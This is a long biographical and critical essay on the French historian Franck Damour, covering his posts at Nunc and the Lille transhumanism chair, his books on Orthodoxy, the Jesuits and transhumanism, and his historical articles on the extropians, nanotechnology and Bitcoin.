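# Franck Damour: career and writings of a French historian of transhumanism

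## Training, posts and books on Christianity

Franck Damour (born 1971) is a French historian who first wrote about Christianity and has written mainly about transhumanism since 2015. He qualified as a history teacher, co-founded the literary review *Nunc* in 2002, and later worked with a research chair on ethics and transhumanism at the Catholic University of Lille. His early books are about Orthodox theology, the afterlife and the legend of Jesuit power.

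Transhumanists hold that science and technology can and should radically extend human abilities and lifespan. Deprez (2021), in *A French History of Transhumanism*, says the movement began in the United States in the 1990s around the philosopher Max More, who combined a call to augment human beings with a libertarian distrust of the state. That date is debatable, and the book Deprez was reviewing, by Alexandre Moatti, looks for the movement's roots in France between 1930 and 1980. Damour (2019), in *La tentazione transumanista*, the Italian translation of a 2015 essay, goes back to the 1920s and treats the movement as a political and technological utopia.

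### The agrégation and *Nunc*

*Franck Damour*, a entry of a few lines from the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), the national library, describes him as a historian and *agrégé* in history, as joint head of *Nunc* in 2011, and as *professeur associé* at the Catholic University of Lille in 2019. These are years in which the descriptions held, and the posts may have begun well before them. Damour had been at *Nunc* since it started, nine years before 2011.

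An *agrégé* has passed the agrégation, the competitive state examination that recruits teachers at the highest secondary grade. The education ministry fixes the number of places each year. Candidates sit long written papers, and the best go on to oral tests before a jury, which fills the places in order of rank. Successful candidates become civil servants. Most teach in lycées, the upper secondary schools, or in the classes that prepare students for the selective *grandes écoles*, though universities also hire some to teach undergraduates. The history examination carries considerable prestige and covers set questions from antiquity to the present, with some geography.

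The agrégation is a teaching qualification. Candidates have to master other people's research and present it well under pressure, whereas a doctorate requires an original thesis. French universities ordinarily require a doctorate for a permanent research post. The BnF mentions no doctorate for Damour, and it doesn't give the year of his agrégation or name any school where he taught.

The first dated step in Damour's career is *Nunc* (Latin for "now"), a cultural review that he and Réginald Gaillard founded in 2002, according to a press release for its annual poetry prize (Nunc, 2019). Its stated purpose is to serve a "global anthropology". In French religious and philosophical writing, "anthropology" often means an account of what a human being is, rather than fieldwork. The editors seem to use it in this sense, since they say they promote whatever in art and thought may help people to grow.

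In practice, much of this is poetry. The review gives two prizes a year to living poets, one for a collection in French and one for a foreign collection. The first selection for the 2019 foreign prize had eight books, nearly all in French translations from small presses, including two from Iraq, two from Argentina and one each from Syria and China. None of them is confessional. The winner and the publisher were each to receive 500 euros. Gaillard, himself a poet and novelist, sat on the jury that year and coordinated the prize with the poet Deborah Heissler. Damour appears in the press release only as a founder, so 2011 remains the last year in which he is documented as being in charge of the review.

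### Books on Orthodoxy, the afterlife and the Jesuits

In 2003, a year after the launch of *Nunc*, Damour published *Olivier Clément, un passeur* with the Quebec religious publisher Anne Sigier. Clément (1921–2009) was a French lay theologian who grew up without religion in the south of France and joined the Orthodox Church as an adult. He taught for decades at Saint-Serge, the theological institute that Russian émigrés had founded in Paris. Like Damour, he was an *agrégé* in history, and he earned his living partly as a lycée teacher.

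In the title of his book, published while Clément was still alive, Damour calls him a *passeur*, a ferryman or someone who takes people across a border. Clément had used the word himself in the title of a 1985 book about two thinkers of the Russian emigration, *Orient-Occident: deux passeurs*. It suits his career, since much of his work explained the Christian East to readers brought up in the Latin West or outside any church. He published conversations with Athenagoras, the Patriarch of Constantinople, in 1969, then *Sources*, an introduction to the early Christian mystics that has also found readers in English, and in 1997 a book on how an Orthodox Christian might regard the papacy. Damour's title suggests that he considered this mediation the most important thing about Clément.

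One of the two *passeurs* of 1985 was Paul Evdokimov (1901–1970), a Russian-born Orthodox theologian who left after the Revolution, settled in France and also taught at Saint-Serge. Damour wrote an afterword to Evdokimov's *Gogol et Dostoïevsky*, a study of the two novelists as religious writers concerned with evil and the possibility of salvation from it. The BnF dates the work to 1961, ten years before Damour was born, so the afterword must belong to a later edition. The library also connects Damour with Clément as the writer of an afterword, but doesn't name the book. Both men may have contributed to the same reissue.

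Two more books soon followed, in which Damour moved away from the Orthodox writers. The title of *Qu'avons-nous fait de l'au-delà ?* (2011) means "What have we done with the hereafter?" It implies that belief in an afterlife has a history and that people can neglect or alter it, and the "we" includes Damour among those responsible. The question was especially relevant in France, where Catholic preaching on hell and purgatory faded during the twentieth century and left many believers with only a vague idea of what to expect after death. The title alone is not enough to establish the book's answer. Damour continued to work on the subject, and the BnF lists his work as a whole under death, transhumanism and immortality, with separate immortality headings for philosophy and religion.

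In *Le pape noir*, Damour (2013) turned to a different kind of belief. The "black pope" is an old nickname for the superior general of the Society of Jesus, the Catholic order known as the Jesuits. The general wears a black cassock and the pope a white one, and the nickname jokingly implies that the general has the real power. It reflects a long tradition of suspicion towards the order. The *Monita secreta*, a forged set of secret instructions that circulated from the early seventeenth century, purported to teach Jesuits how to win over widows and princes. In the 1840s, the historians Jules Michelet and Edgar Quinet attacked the order in lectures at the Collège de France, and Eugène Sue created a scheming Jesuit villain in *Le Juif errant*, which reached a vast newspaper readership.

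Damour's subtitle, *genèse d'un mythe* (the genesis of a myth), indicates that he regards the story of Jesuit power as a legend and is tracing its origins. The library of the theology faculty in Granada classes the book under controversies about the Jesuits. It is a short book for general readers, with 140 small pages, and the Brussels publisher Lessius issued it in a series called the *Petite Bibliothèque Jésuite*. A Jesuit series is a natural home for a book that treats anti-Jesuit suspicion as myth, but that does not make the history wrong. Most historians would agree that the order never had the hidden command over governments that its enemies imagined. Jesuit confessors and schools did have real influence at Catholic courts, however, and a good account of the myth has to explain how that influence fed the belief in hidden command.

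The method of *Le pape noir* also anticipates Damour's later work on transhumanism. A historian of a myth asks who spread an idea and what they gained by it, and can ask the same about predictions of the human species' future. The historian Olivier Dard, one of Damour's later co-editors, had already studied a similar myth, the "synarchy", a supposed secret society that French conspiracy theorists believed ran the state.

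Damour's religious interests continued after he turned to transhumanism. He dedicated his first book on the subject, a 2015 essay, to the theologian Olivier Clément, whom the dedication in the Italian edition calls simply a "humanist". The essay's introduction opens with lines from the novelist Dostoevsky about people who feel ashamed of having a real body with blood in it and would prefer to be born from an idea. Both writers figure in Damour's earlier work. The dedication and quotation do not show how far the essay relies on Orthodox theology in its argument.

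### The Lille chair

Damour is affiliated with the Catholic University of Lille, which has an unusual position in French higher education. An 1875 law allowed private bodies to open their own faculties, and Catholics soon did so in Lille, Paris and several other cities. In 1880 a republican government reserved the conferring of degrees to the state and barred private institutions from calling themselves universities. The name is still in everyday use, but students at Catholic institutions generally obtain national degrees through an agreement with a public university or an examination before a state jury.

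The legal body at Lille is the Institut Catholique de Lille, an association under the 1875 law. Since 2015 it has held EESPIG status, which the state grants to non-profit private institutions that contribute to public higher education, and Institut Catholique de Lille (2025) still uses that label. The institute's five faculties form the core of a larger federation that includes engineering and business schools and a hospital group. Université Catholique de Lille's *Maître de conférences*, a 2021 job advertisement, gave the federation's size as nearly 30,000 students. Research there goes through much the same official channels as elsewhere.

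The Université Catholique de Lille created a department of ethics in 1984, which became ETHICS EA 7446 in 2016, according to Université Catholique de Lille (2024). ETHICS is an English acronym for Experiments, Transhumanism, Human Interactions, Care and Society, and EA stands for *équipe d'accueil*, a ministry label for recognised university research teams. By 2021 the unit had four teams. One worked on medical ethics, one ran experiments in anthropology, and two were chairs, on the ethics of influence and on transhumanism.

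The transhumanism chair, a funded research programme with its own staff, dates from 2016 and received co-funding from the Hauts-de-France region. Its holder, or director, in 2021 was the philosopher David Doat, who has also written and edited books with Damour. At that time the chair employed two lecturers, two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students on contracts shared with companies, and it also had five associate researchers.

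The chair's staff spent the first three years tracing the genealogy of transhumanist movements and mapping their various currents, which the university called "cartography". This is historians' work, and Damour had published a book on the subject before the chair existed. From about 2019 the emphasis shifted towards the beliefs and images that people bring to technology, including in hospitals and companies. The staff's working hypothesis was that stories about future human beings are inseparable from the social movements and technical systems around them.

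The chair's seminar shows the shift under way. Université Catholique de Lille's *Séminaire « Imaginaires technologiques »*, the programme for 2018–2019, announced a fourth cycle, on the philosophy of technology. The organisers started from the philosopher Philip Brey's distinction between two "empirical turns" in the field. In the first, in the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers trained in the tradition of Heidegger dropped some of its assumptions but still asked what technology does to society and the human condition. In the second, philosophers tried to explain the practices and products of engineering apart from their social effects. The Lille organisers objected that both groups had left out language, symbols and imagination. In their view, what people say and hope about a device always helps to determine how they use it. This makes transhumanism one example among others of a technological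 imagination. The visiting speakers included the philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and Andrew Feenberg. Damour was not among the speakers or organisers named for that year.

Université Catholique de Lille's *Le transhumanisme*, the programme for 2019–2020, lists Damour and Fernand Doridot as the seminar's two contacts. After spending earlier years on the origins of transhumanist ideas, the organisers wanted to ask practitioners whether they saw transhumanism as a media commotion remote from their daily work or as something that interfered with it. The seven guests included a computer scientist, a psychoanalyst and the neurobiologist Hervé Chneiweiss, who chaired the ethics committee of Inserm, the national medical research institute. Each guest was assigned one or two respondents, who were to open the discussion with a reply. Damour, a historian of Christianity who had moved on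 to transhumanism, and Doat were scheduled to respond on 11 March to Éric Salobir, a theologian who advised the Holy See on media and technology.

The chair was called "Éthique et Transhumanisme" in the 2018–2019 programme and "Éthique, Technologie et Transhumanismes" a year later. According to the 2021 advertisement, it would take another name for 2021–2022 because its research, initially limited to transhumanism, had expanded beyond it.

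The BnF lists Damour as *professeur associé* for 2019, while the seminar programme lists him as *chercheur associé à Ethics*, an associate researcher of the unit. Neither title corresponds to an American associate professor. In French public universities, a *professeur associé* is normally a practitioner from another profession on a temporary, often part-time appointment, and an associate researcher is usually attached to a team but has a main job elsewhere. The programme's wording deserves more weight than the library's note because the Université Catholique de Lille was describing its own seminar organiser. Either title would be compatible with a career based on the agrégation, whereas the lectureship that the chair advertised in 2021 required a doctorate.

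Damour's last dated post on record is associate researcher at Lille in 2019–2020. *The First Blockchain*, his more recent article on Bitcoin and religion, gives a Lille university e-mail address for correspondence. It appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, and carries the imprint of the Open Library of Humanities, which took over the journal in 2024. The address is evidence of a continuing tie to the university, but it does not establish what position, if any, he now holds there.

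## The 2015 essay on transhumanism and the books that followed it

Damour's first book on transhumanism, *La tentation transhumaniste* (The Transhumanist Temptation), was published in 2015 by Salvator, a Catholic publisher in Paris. It is a critical essay for general readers. Damour argues that the transhumanist utopia now has powerful financial backers, and that it attracts people because it exaggerates wishes they already have.

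### From the afterlife to "a-mortality"

Damour had published his book on the afterlife four years before the essay, and he returns to the same interest in its first pages. He takes the title of his introduction from the Greek poet Hesiod, who described a golden race who "lived like gods", never grew old and died as if falling asleep. Damour regards this as an old dream that changed under the influence of the Bible, when people moved the golden age from the past into the future. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon expected human work to bring it about, and his list of hopes included longer life, slower ageing and the creation of new species. In Damour's view, scientists, business people and politicians now treat such a list as a programme and expect results, which is new.

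Damour says that transhumanists mostly seek "a-mortality" rather than immortality. An a-mortal person could still die in an accident but would not die of old age. Drawing on the history of death, he likens the cryonics movement, whose members arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival, to the nineteenth-century campaign for cremation. In a footnote, he also connects the wish not to age with the spread of cremation. He writes that Westerners no longer trust the earth that most of them once farmed and have literally become "extra-terrestrials".

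Damour seems to have come to transhumanism through the question of death. The dedication to Clément also supports this inference, because it connects a book about the future of humanism with his earlier religious studies. But Damour himself says he studies the movement because it has wealthy supporters and has received little attention in France, where he thinks only a few writers, such as the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier and the essayist Jean-Claude Guillebaud, had taken it seriously.

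### A utopia with backers

The essay opens with James Cameron's film *Avatar* (2009), in which the army transfers the mind of a paraplegic marine, Jake Sully, into a body cloned from an alien people, the Na'vi. Damour distinguishes a gentle, "feminine" technology in the film, which lets Sully leave his damaged body and live in harmony with a forest, from a predatory, "masculine" one, which is used to strip the planet of a rare mineral. Sully eventually gives up his original body for good. Damour calls *Avatar* one of the first films to develop transhumanist ideas, but this is hard to accept, since films had depicted mind transfer and redesigned bodies for decades. *Avatar* is better evidence for the more modest claim that a huge audience could enjoy the thought of leaving the human body behind.

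Damour uses "utopia" to mean a general picture of the world that gives researchers aims and makes separate projects look like parts of one effort, rather than just an impossible ideal. He calls this a "metaphysical research programme", a phrase the philosopher Karl Popper applied to Darwinism. His main official example is a June 2002 report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. The report predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) would converge and greatly improve human performance. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, was a senior official at the foundation and also worked on the transhumanists' *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

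Damour's best example of private support is Singularity University, a training and research centre in Silicon Valley. Ray Kurzweil, an engineer and entrepreneur, and Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, founded it in 2008, a date that Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) also gives. It occupied part of a NASA research site and charged 25,000 dollars for a course, and its sponsors included Google, Nokia, Cisco and Genentech. Google also hired Kurzweil and set up Calico, a company that researches ageing. Damour concludes that Google was close to becoming the leading force in NBIC convergence. He thinks its managers wanted to control new markets but also believed in the project, because they thought more like engineers than business people.

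The money existed, but it is less clear how much of it went to transhumanism. Some of the Singularity University projects Damour mentions are quite ordinary, such as a warning system for natural disasters and a network for renting out private cars. He admits that many people who direct research do not share the transhumanist utopia, and that he cannot tie the inventions he lists directly to transhumanist ideas. His figure for the National Science Foundation's grants in 2011, 61 billion dollars, is about nine times the agency's actual budget. The evidence supports shared aims and some shared personnel, but does not establish that transhumanists were steering public research.

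Damour's emphasis on Google is partly open to another objection. In *Malédiction des objets absents*, a thesis based on fieldwork among French transhumanists, Dorthe (2019) observed that public debate tends to blame distant powers such as Silicon Valley and overlook the organised activists. Damour does cover the activists' associations, journals and congresses in a long section of a chapter, but he points to the companies when he explains why the movement matters.

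### Kurzweil and the Singularity

Kurzweil took the term "singularity" from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He uses it for a point around 2045 when he expects machine intelligence to far surpass human intelligence, after which the future becomes impossible to foresee. He argues that each advance makes the next one quicker, so that a few years could eventually bring as much change as the previous twenty thousand. In one passage Damour adds that the machine should become conscious of itself in 2045, though the forecast of superior intelligence does not require this.

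Damour describes the Singularity as a renamed *Grand Soir*, the "great evening" on which French revolutionaries expected the old order to collapse. He considers this technical forecast political because people who expect a single event to change everything have less reason to argue about laws or institutions in the meantime.

Damour also objects that transhumanists simply assume that if engineers connect enough computers, the increase in quantity will eventually become a difference in kind. This was a fair complaint in 2015, and experience has only partly answered it. Larger systems with more training data did acquire abilities that smaller ones lacked, but engineers also had to invent new designs and training methods. Damour goes too far when he adds that transhumanists have no interest in knowledge and care only about increasing the power of the individual, since he himself counts a great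 many working scientists among them.

In his introduction, Damour quotes a long, exuberant list of desires, including transgenic feasts, making love in space and living for "twenty years or two centuries". He attributes it to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), using a translation from a French journal article. But Les Mutants had already used almost exactly the same words in *Manifeste des Mutants*, a French text with a copyright date of 2003. The misattribution may have begun in the journal article. Les Mutants wrote the passage as part of a provocation against the precautionary principle, demanding a "principle of imprecaution" instead, so it is not evidence of what Kurzweil predicts.

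A similar slip occurs in the Italian edition, which attributes a letter to "Mother Nature" rejecting the tyranny of ageing first to the biologist Aubrey de Grey and, shortly afterwards, to its real author, Max More. Neither error affects the main argument, but anyone quoting a transhumanist from the essay should check the original first.

### Humanism and posthumanism

Damour distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism, which other critics often confuse with it. Transhumanism is a particular utopia with an organised following, while posthumanism covers a much wider set of currents whose adherents think modern humanism is outdated. Most transhumanists disagree with them and claim to continue humanism, citing Renaissance and Enlightenment writers in support.

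Damour disputes transhumanists' claim to these ancestors, and his main example is Pico della Mirandola, the fifteenth-century philosopher who imagined God telling Adam to choose his own form. Transhumanists quote the speech as an early call for people to redesign themselves. Damour replies that Pico was writing about the moral freedom to sink to the level of the beasts or rise towards the divine through inner effort. Condorcet is a harder case for Damour, because the Enlightenment philosopher hoped, much like present-day transhumanists, that death might one day come only from accidents or a very slow decline. Damour answers that Condorcet still placed human progress within the order of nature, and Bacon within God's creation, whereas transhumanists recognise only human engineering.

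He makes similar distinctions on the posthumanist side. The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave transhumanists the idea that thought is a kind of calculation. But at the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953 they were trying to rebuild knowledge and society together, while transhumanists start from the individual. The French philosophers Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida have even less in common with transhumanists such as More, who mocks the fashion for treating Enlightenment ideas as naive. Damour sees only an indirect connection, in that American academics who built on such work prepared the ground for transhumanism by questioning the boundaries between nature and culture or human and machine. This correction is useful because people who doubt that human beings are special may not want to enhance themselves with technology.

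The separation from humanism is harder to maintain. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, a sympathetic philosophical study, Hottois (2013) described transhumanism, properly understood, as a progressive humanism that can absorb revolutions in science and technology. In *Opposer l'humanisme au transhumanisme a-t-il un sens ?*, Hoch (2018) reached a related conclusion from a critical position. Drawing on Damour's essay, he thinks humanists and transhumanists both tend to treat the world, and eventually human nature, as a project to master. His example is the "parental project" in French bioethics law. An embryo created in a laboratory has a future only if its parents intend to have a child, so its life depends on their will. If Hoch is right, critics cannot simply defend humanism against transhumanism, because humanism is the source of what they oppose.

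Damour's best answer contrasts learning with an "update". He argues that for humanists, people improve through study and effort in a community with common values, whereas transhumanists would replace this with equipment and turn the community into a crowd of consumers. The contrast holds for someone who wants to acquire a language without learning it. But Damour also quotes a campaign by Humanity+, the main transhumanist association, for universal access to enabling technologies, expressly including education and medicine. His description of a crowd of consumers does not fit that campaign well.

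Damour is least convincing when he connects transhumanism with campaigns for sexual minorities and transgender people. He argues that both follow the same logic of removing distinctions that humanists had thought essential, and notes that transgender associations attended transhumanist congresses. Their attendance shows contact and perhaps some sympathy, but it is weak evidence about the aims of people who want legal recognition or medical treatment and may not want to go beyond the human condition.

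### Ordinary wishes and the limits of the argument

Damour argues that transhumanism deserves study, even by people who find its promises absurd. He compares it to a caricature, which exaggerates existing features until they are obvious. People already want to run longer, remember without effort, recover from every illness and choose their children's qualities. Students take drugs to concentrate, and patients take antidepressants that treat them but also change their moods. In his view, transhumanists give these scattered practices the common story they lacked.

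Damour's clearest examples of how treatment can become human enhancement in the public imagination are the athletes Aimée Mullins and Oscar Pistorius, who both competed on prosthetic legs and worked as models. Mullins liked to say that she had "twelve pairs of legs", which let her change her height and made her friends envious. Damour notes that admirers present the two as early examples of people whom a machine has made better than normal. However, the Court of Arbitration for Sport let Pistorius race against able-bodied runners in 2008 because athletics officials had not proved that his blades gave him an overall advantage. Damour wants the discussion to include the experience of disabled and sick people as well as the ambitions of the healthy.

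He finds the same unease in *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series about humanoid household robots called hubots. A widower cannot bring himself to recycle a defective robot he has become fond of, and in another episode the characters debate whether sexual violence against a machine is a crime. Damour admires these scenes because they make people ask how they define themselves. He is disappointed that the writers increasingly treat hostility to the robots as prejudice, which he thinks settles the question too soon.

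Damour himself thinks people should neither accept transhumanism as fate nor reject it without discussion. He asks whether we must say goodbye to a human being who has to learn, who suffers and who dies. The book's structure suggests an answer. Its introduction is about people who lived like gods, its third chapter is called "Rethinking humanism", and its closing pages are titled "Living as human beings". Damour also connects humanism with accepting finitude, meaning that human beings define themselves partly by what they are not. He therefore seems to want a humanism that gives limits a positive value, not just a return to the modern version.

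This argument does not depend on whether the promised technologies work. Damour cites the biologist Éric Le Bourg, who thinks that forecasts of lives lasting several centuries are marketing with no serious scientific basis. Damour replies that the projects go ahead anyway, with large budgets. For him, the real utopia is an "ideological conversion" after which people would regard old age and death as faults to repair. A company could help bring that about even if it failed to stop ageing. But the fear of a new human species, or of machines that absorb their makers, is weaker if the technologies fail. *Transhumanisme*, an article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of the French national research centre, contains both kinds of criticism. It dismisses the promise of very long life as fantasy, and also warns that enhancements might divide the rich from the poor, which could happen only if the enhancements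 worked.

The technical chapters now read as a record of hopes around 2014. Google sold the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2017, and its prize for a private moon landing expired in 2018 without a winner. The European Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Artificial intelligence, however, has advanced considerably. Damour described two routes to it, imitating brains and using enormous quantities of data, and engineers on the second route have since built systems that converse, write software and prove new theorems. His emphasis on Google's interest in data looks sounder today than much of what he wrote about nanotechnology.

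Calling transhumanism utopian does not refute it either, since many people once thought the abolition of slavery utopian. Damour's more serious objection, in a passage Hoch quotes, is that transhumanists take forces already at work in our time, present them as our destiny and want "to make us love these forces". He is accusing them of disguising a choice as a necessity. The accusation applies well to predictions of the Singularity, but less well to More, who demands that individuals decide for themselves how long to live.

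Transhumanists have also answered the charge that their movement is libertarian. Damour reports that a democratic wing under the sociologist James Hughes had become the majority by 2006, but he interprets the new tone and the new name, Humanity+ (adopted in 2008, according to Institut Diderot), largely as a strategy to reassure the public. In *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, Roux (2017), the president of the French transhumanist association, readily accepted that the movement had begun in a libertarian setting. He was not replying to Damour in particular, but he presented "technoprogressism", his own more social version, as a real development in transhumanist thought. The two accounts are compatible, since an association can change its views and also want to improve its public image.

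In a 2018 review of a later book by Hottois for La Vie des idées, the philosopher Stanislas Deprez reports that Hottois answers the charge of selfishness by denying that the search for a-mortality is egoism. This reply has some weight, since a person can want a longer life for others as much as for himself, and ordinary medicine rests on that wish. But it does not address Damour's other concern, that people who treat death purely as a loss of further experiences may no longer see any value in a life that ends.

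### The books of 2016 and 2018

Damour returned to this concern a year later in *Heureux les mortels car ils sont vivants* ("Blessed are the mortals, for they are alive"). The title imitates the Beatitudes, the blessings in the Gospel of Matthew, and brings back his older religious vocabulary. Most of the Beatitudes promise a future reward to people such as those who mourn or hunger for justice, but Damour calls mortals blessed because they are alive now. The title alone suggests that the book defends mortal life, which would make it a more positive companion to the essay's criticism of a-mortality.

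*Transhumanisme, quel avenir pour l'humanité ?* ("Transhumanism, what future for humanity?", 2018) has a more neutral title. Damour wrote it with Doat in the early years of the Lille chair. About forty-five pages near the beginning cover the movement's history, which Damour had covered in part of one chapter in the 2015 essay.

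## Historical articles and edited volumes on transhumanism

Between 2018 and 2024, Damour also published four articles in academic journals on the history of the transhumanist movement and on two technologies its members promoted, nanotechnology and digital money. In the articles on technology, he asks how far a small group of enthusiasts could influence industries much larger than their movement, a question left open by his 2015 essay. He has also co-edited at least four collections. Two of his co-editors, Olivier Dard and Stanislas Deprez, have taken part in a French dispute over when transhumanism began.

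### The extropians as a vanguard

*Le mouvement transhumaniste* (Damour, 2018), a fourteen-page article in the history journal *Vingtième Siècle*, offered "historical approaches" to what Damour still called a technological utopia. He has since cited the article for the view that extropianism, the libertarian-leaning current around Max More, was in many ways the movement's vanguard.

More and Tom Bell founded Extropy in 1988. The name means the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down into disorder, and Damour insists in *The First Blockchain* that they meant it literally. They wanted to end ageing, increase human abilities and settle space. Damour counts about a dozen active members, who spread their ideas through a magazine, a mailing list and conferences, and he estimates they had a few hundred sympathisers by the end of the 1990s.

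Damour calls the extropians a vanguard because later transhumanists copied their way of working. The extropians wrote a common charter, the Extropian Principles, which anticipated the Transhumanist Declaration. They preferred speculating about future technologies to experimenting with existing ones, and they tried to influence public debate as a think tank would. This account is convincing about the movement's habits but fits its politics less well, since Damour himself says the majority had moved towards social democracy by 2006. He allows for this by saying that transhumanists still use extropian positions as a standard, whether they conform to them or keep their distance. By studying charters and mailing lists, he also supplies some of what Dorthe found missing from public discussion.

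### Drexler, Bainbridge and nanotechnology

The second article of 2018, *Les nanotechnologies comme technologie transhumaniste*, appeared in an issue of *L'Homme et la société* on the "man-machine". Damour (2018) asks what role transhumanism plays in industrial projects and how such a utopia connects with American capitalism. He argues that Eric Drexler was decisive in developing the nanotechnology project, and that the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge helped to mobilise the public and private capital that put it into effect.

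Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. Drexler gave the word a much more ambitious meaning in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a bestseller about "assemblers", tiny machines that would position molecules one by one and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Such machines might also repair damaged cells. This made the book important to supporters of cryonics, who needed to explain how a future doctor could revive a frozen body.

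Drexler also founded the Foresight Institute to promote the field. In the 2015 essay, Damour describes it as both a think tank and a foundation that directs grants. He lists advisers including Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, but also Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The list shows that transhumanists had ties to respected figures, but not that those figures shared their aims.

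Drexler probably influenced public expectations. He popularised the word "nanotechnology", and in 1992 he explained molecular manufacturing to a US Senate subcommittee under Al Gore. His influence on laboratory work is harder to establish. Physicists at IBM built the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981 for their own reasons, and their colleagues used one to move single atoms in 1989. After the federal government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, most of the money went to materials, electronics and chemistry. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the initiative, argued publicly that Drexler's assemblers could not work, because mechanical "fingers" made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Scientists could therefore accept the funding that came with the excitement about nanotechnology while rejecting assemblers,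 which had caused much of that excitement.

The dates also raise a difficulty, because *Engines of Creation* came out two years before More and Bell founded Extropy, which Damour considers the first structured transhumanist movement. Drexler cannot have taken his project from it. He did belong to an older Californian milieu of space enthusiasts and cryonicists, which one can call transhumanist in a looser sense. But Damour's later research on the extropian mailing list found that the people around Drexler were its largest group. This suggests that nanotechnology helped transhumanism at least as much as transhumanism helped it.

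Bainbridge's part came later and was more bureaucratic. He edited the 2002 report on converging technologies with Mihail Roco, the engineer who had led the planning of the federal initiative. The editor of such a report can bring officials, scientists and executives together and give them a common purpose, though he does not hand out the money himself. Here the purpose was "improving human performance", which separate agencies and firms could use to justify their projects. Damour adds in the essay that this matters economically because markets are short-term, so a state that commits itself to a technology reassures private investors. The Republican politician Newt Gingrich, who was also active in an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, contributed to the report.

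The initiative was already two years old when the report appeared, so Bainbridge's influence cannot explain why the funding began. At most, he helped widen its purpose. His influence is clearest in Europe, where the European Commission set up an expert group at the end of 2003 to prepare a response to the American plans. The group had to take a position on human enhancement because the Americans had put it on the agenda. It largely declined to follow the American approach, preferring technologies that would serve the mind to those that would redesign it.

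A historian can learn from such a case who held an idea, what office they held, and whether their words got into official documents. These findings make it hard to dismiss transhumanism as a hobby, but they don't establish what governments would have done without Drexler and Bainbridge. That requires comparisons, and Damour provides some in the essay but doesn't use them for this purpose. He reports that thirty-five countries had joined the race and were together spending 9 billion dollars a year, about a third of it in the United States. In France, the CNRS made nanoscience a priority in 2002 and came to employ some 3,500 people on it, although he thinks hardly anyone there took transhumanism seriously. Japan also invested heavily. Fear of falling behind economically seems enough to explain most of this spending, and the transhumanists' contribution is more visible in the promises that accompanied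 it.

### The extropians and Bitcoin

The connection is closer for digital money, because some of its designers were also on the extropian mailing list. The title of Damour's *The extropianist utopia, a growth medium for blockchain* (2023) compares extropianism to a *milieu de culture*, the substance in which biologists grow microbes. The comparison implies that the extropians nourished the idea, but not necessarily that they originated it. A blockchain, of which Bitcoin was the first, is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority. Each new block of entries is mathematically tied to the one before.

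Damour returned to the subject a year later in *The First Blockchain*, written for a research seminar on blockchain and theology at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris. His sources are the extropian and cryptography mailing lists, the magazine *Extropy* and the founding texts of digital money. He identified about half of the network by analysing the e-mail addresses on the extropian list around 1991. Nearly all were men, and most worked with computers. He sorts the active contributors into three circles. The largest gathered around Drexler, and another consisted of computer scientists, many of them cryptographers. The third formed around More and included cryonicists and members of Hans Moravec's robotics laboratory. Only Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, belonged to all three.

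Damour concludes that digital money, nanotechnology and cryonics were a single programme for the extropians and that historians should study them together. Merkle's place at the centre of the network diagram supports this, but one man's position is weak evidence that the three were "intrinsically linked". The half of the network that Damour could not identify may also have differed from the half he could. People who write from a university or company address are easier to trace, so the method probably makes the extropians look more professional than they were.

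The Extropians took up digital money in the winter of 1992–93. The cryptographer David Chaum had already designed untraceable electronic cash, but it still depended on banks. Extropians such as Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, many of whom read the economist Friedrich Hayek and distrusted the state, wanted money that needed no bank. The obstacle was "double spending". Anyone can copy a digital coin, so somebody has to check that its owner has not already spent it.

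Damour divides Bitcoin into five technical elements and credits two of them, the system of hashes and mining, to people in the extropian network. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a Merkle tree, the computer combines the hashes of individual transactions step by step until a single hash represents the whole block, so changing any transaction changes the result. In mining, computers compete to solve laborious puzzles and earn new money for doing so. In 1998 Wei Dai proposed paying people for such work in a new currency, and Szabo designed "bit gold", in which the answer to each puzzle became part of the next, giving the entries a fixed order. Finney built a working prototype in 2004. When the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto published the Bitcoin design in 2008, Finney replied at once and helped to test the program.

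This evidence is much stronger than Damour's evidence for nanotechnology because it consists of named people, dated messages and working parts, but it should still be discounted somewhat. Merkle invented his tree in 1979, nine years before Extropy existed. Nakamoto's paper credits the method of chaining timestamps mainly to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who do not appear in Damour's account, and does not cite Szabo. Nakamoto also told Dai by e-mail in 2008 that another cryptographer had only just pointed out the similarity between their schemes. Damour writes that Bitcoin cannot be linked exclusively to Extropy, because the idea of digital money was circulating throughout California. The growth medium is a good metaphor for what he found, since the extropians kept an unfashionable project going for a decade and one of them became Bitcoin's first capable user.

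In the rest of the article, Damour returns to his earliest interests and looks for religion in the technology. Bitcoin's users joke about a hidden prophet, heretics and true believers. He thinks the jokes also lend authority to a currency without a state and distract from its electricity consumption and from the small group of experts who govern it. But he is mainly interested in Szabo. In "The God Protocols" (1997), Szabo imagined a perfect intermediary, a God to whom everyone sends private information and who returns only the correct result. In a later essay on clocks, Szabo treated measured time as a fair way to gauge the sacrifices people make for one another. Damour compares these ideas with medieval arguments about whether a lender who charges interest is stealing time. He calls such borrowed concepts "theologemes", units of theological meaning used outside religion, and argues that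 they form a "theological matrix" of the blockchain.

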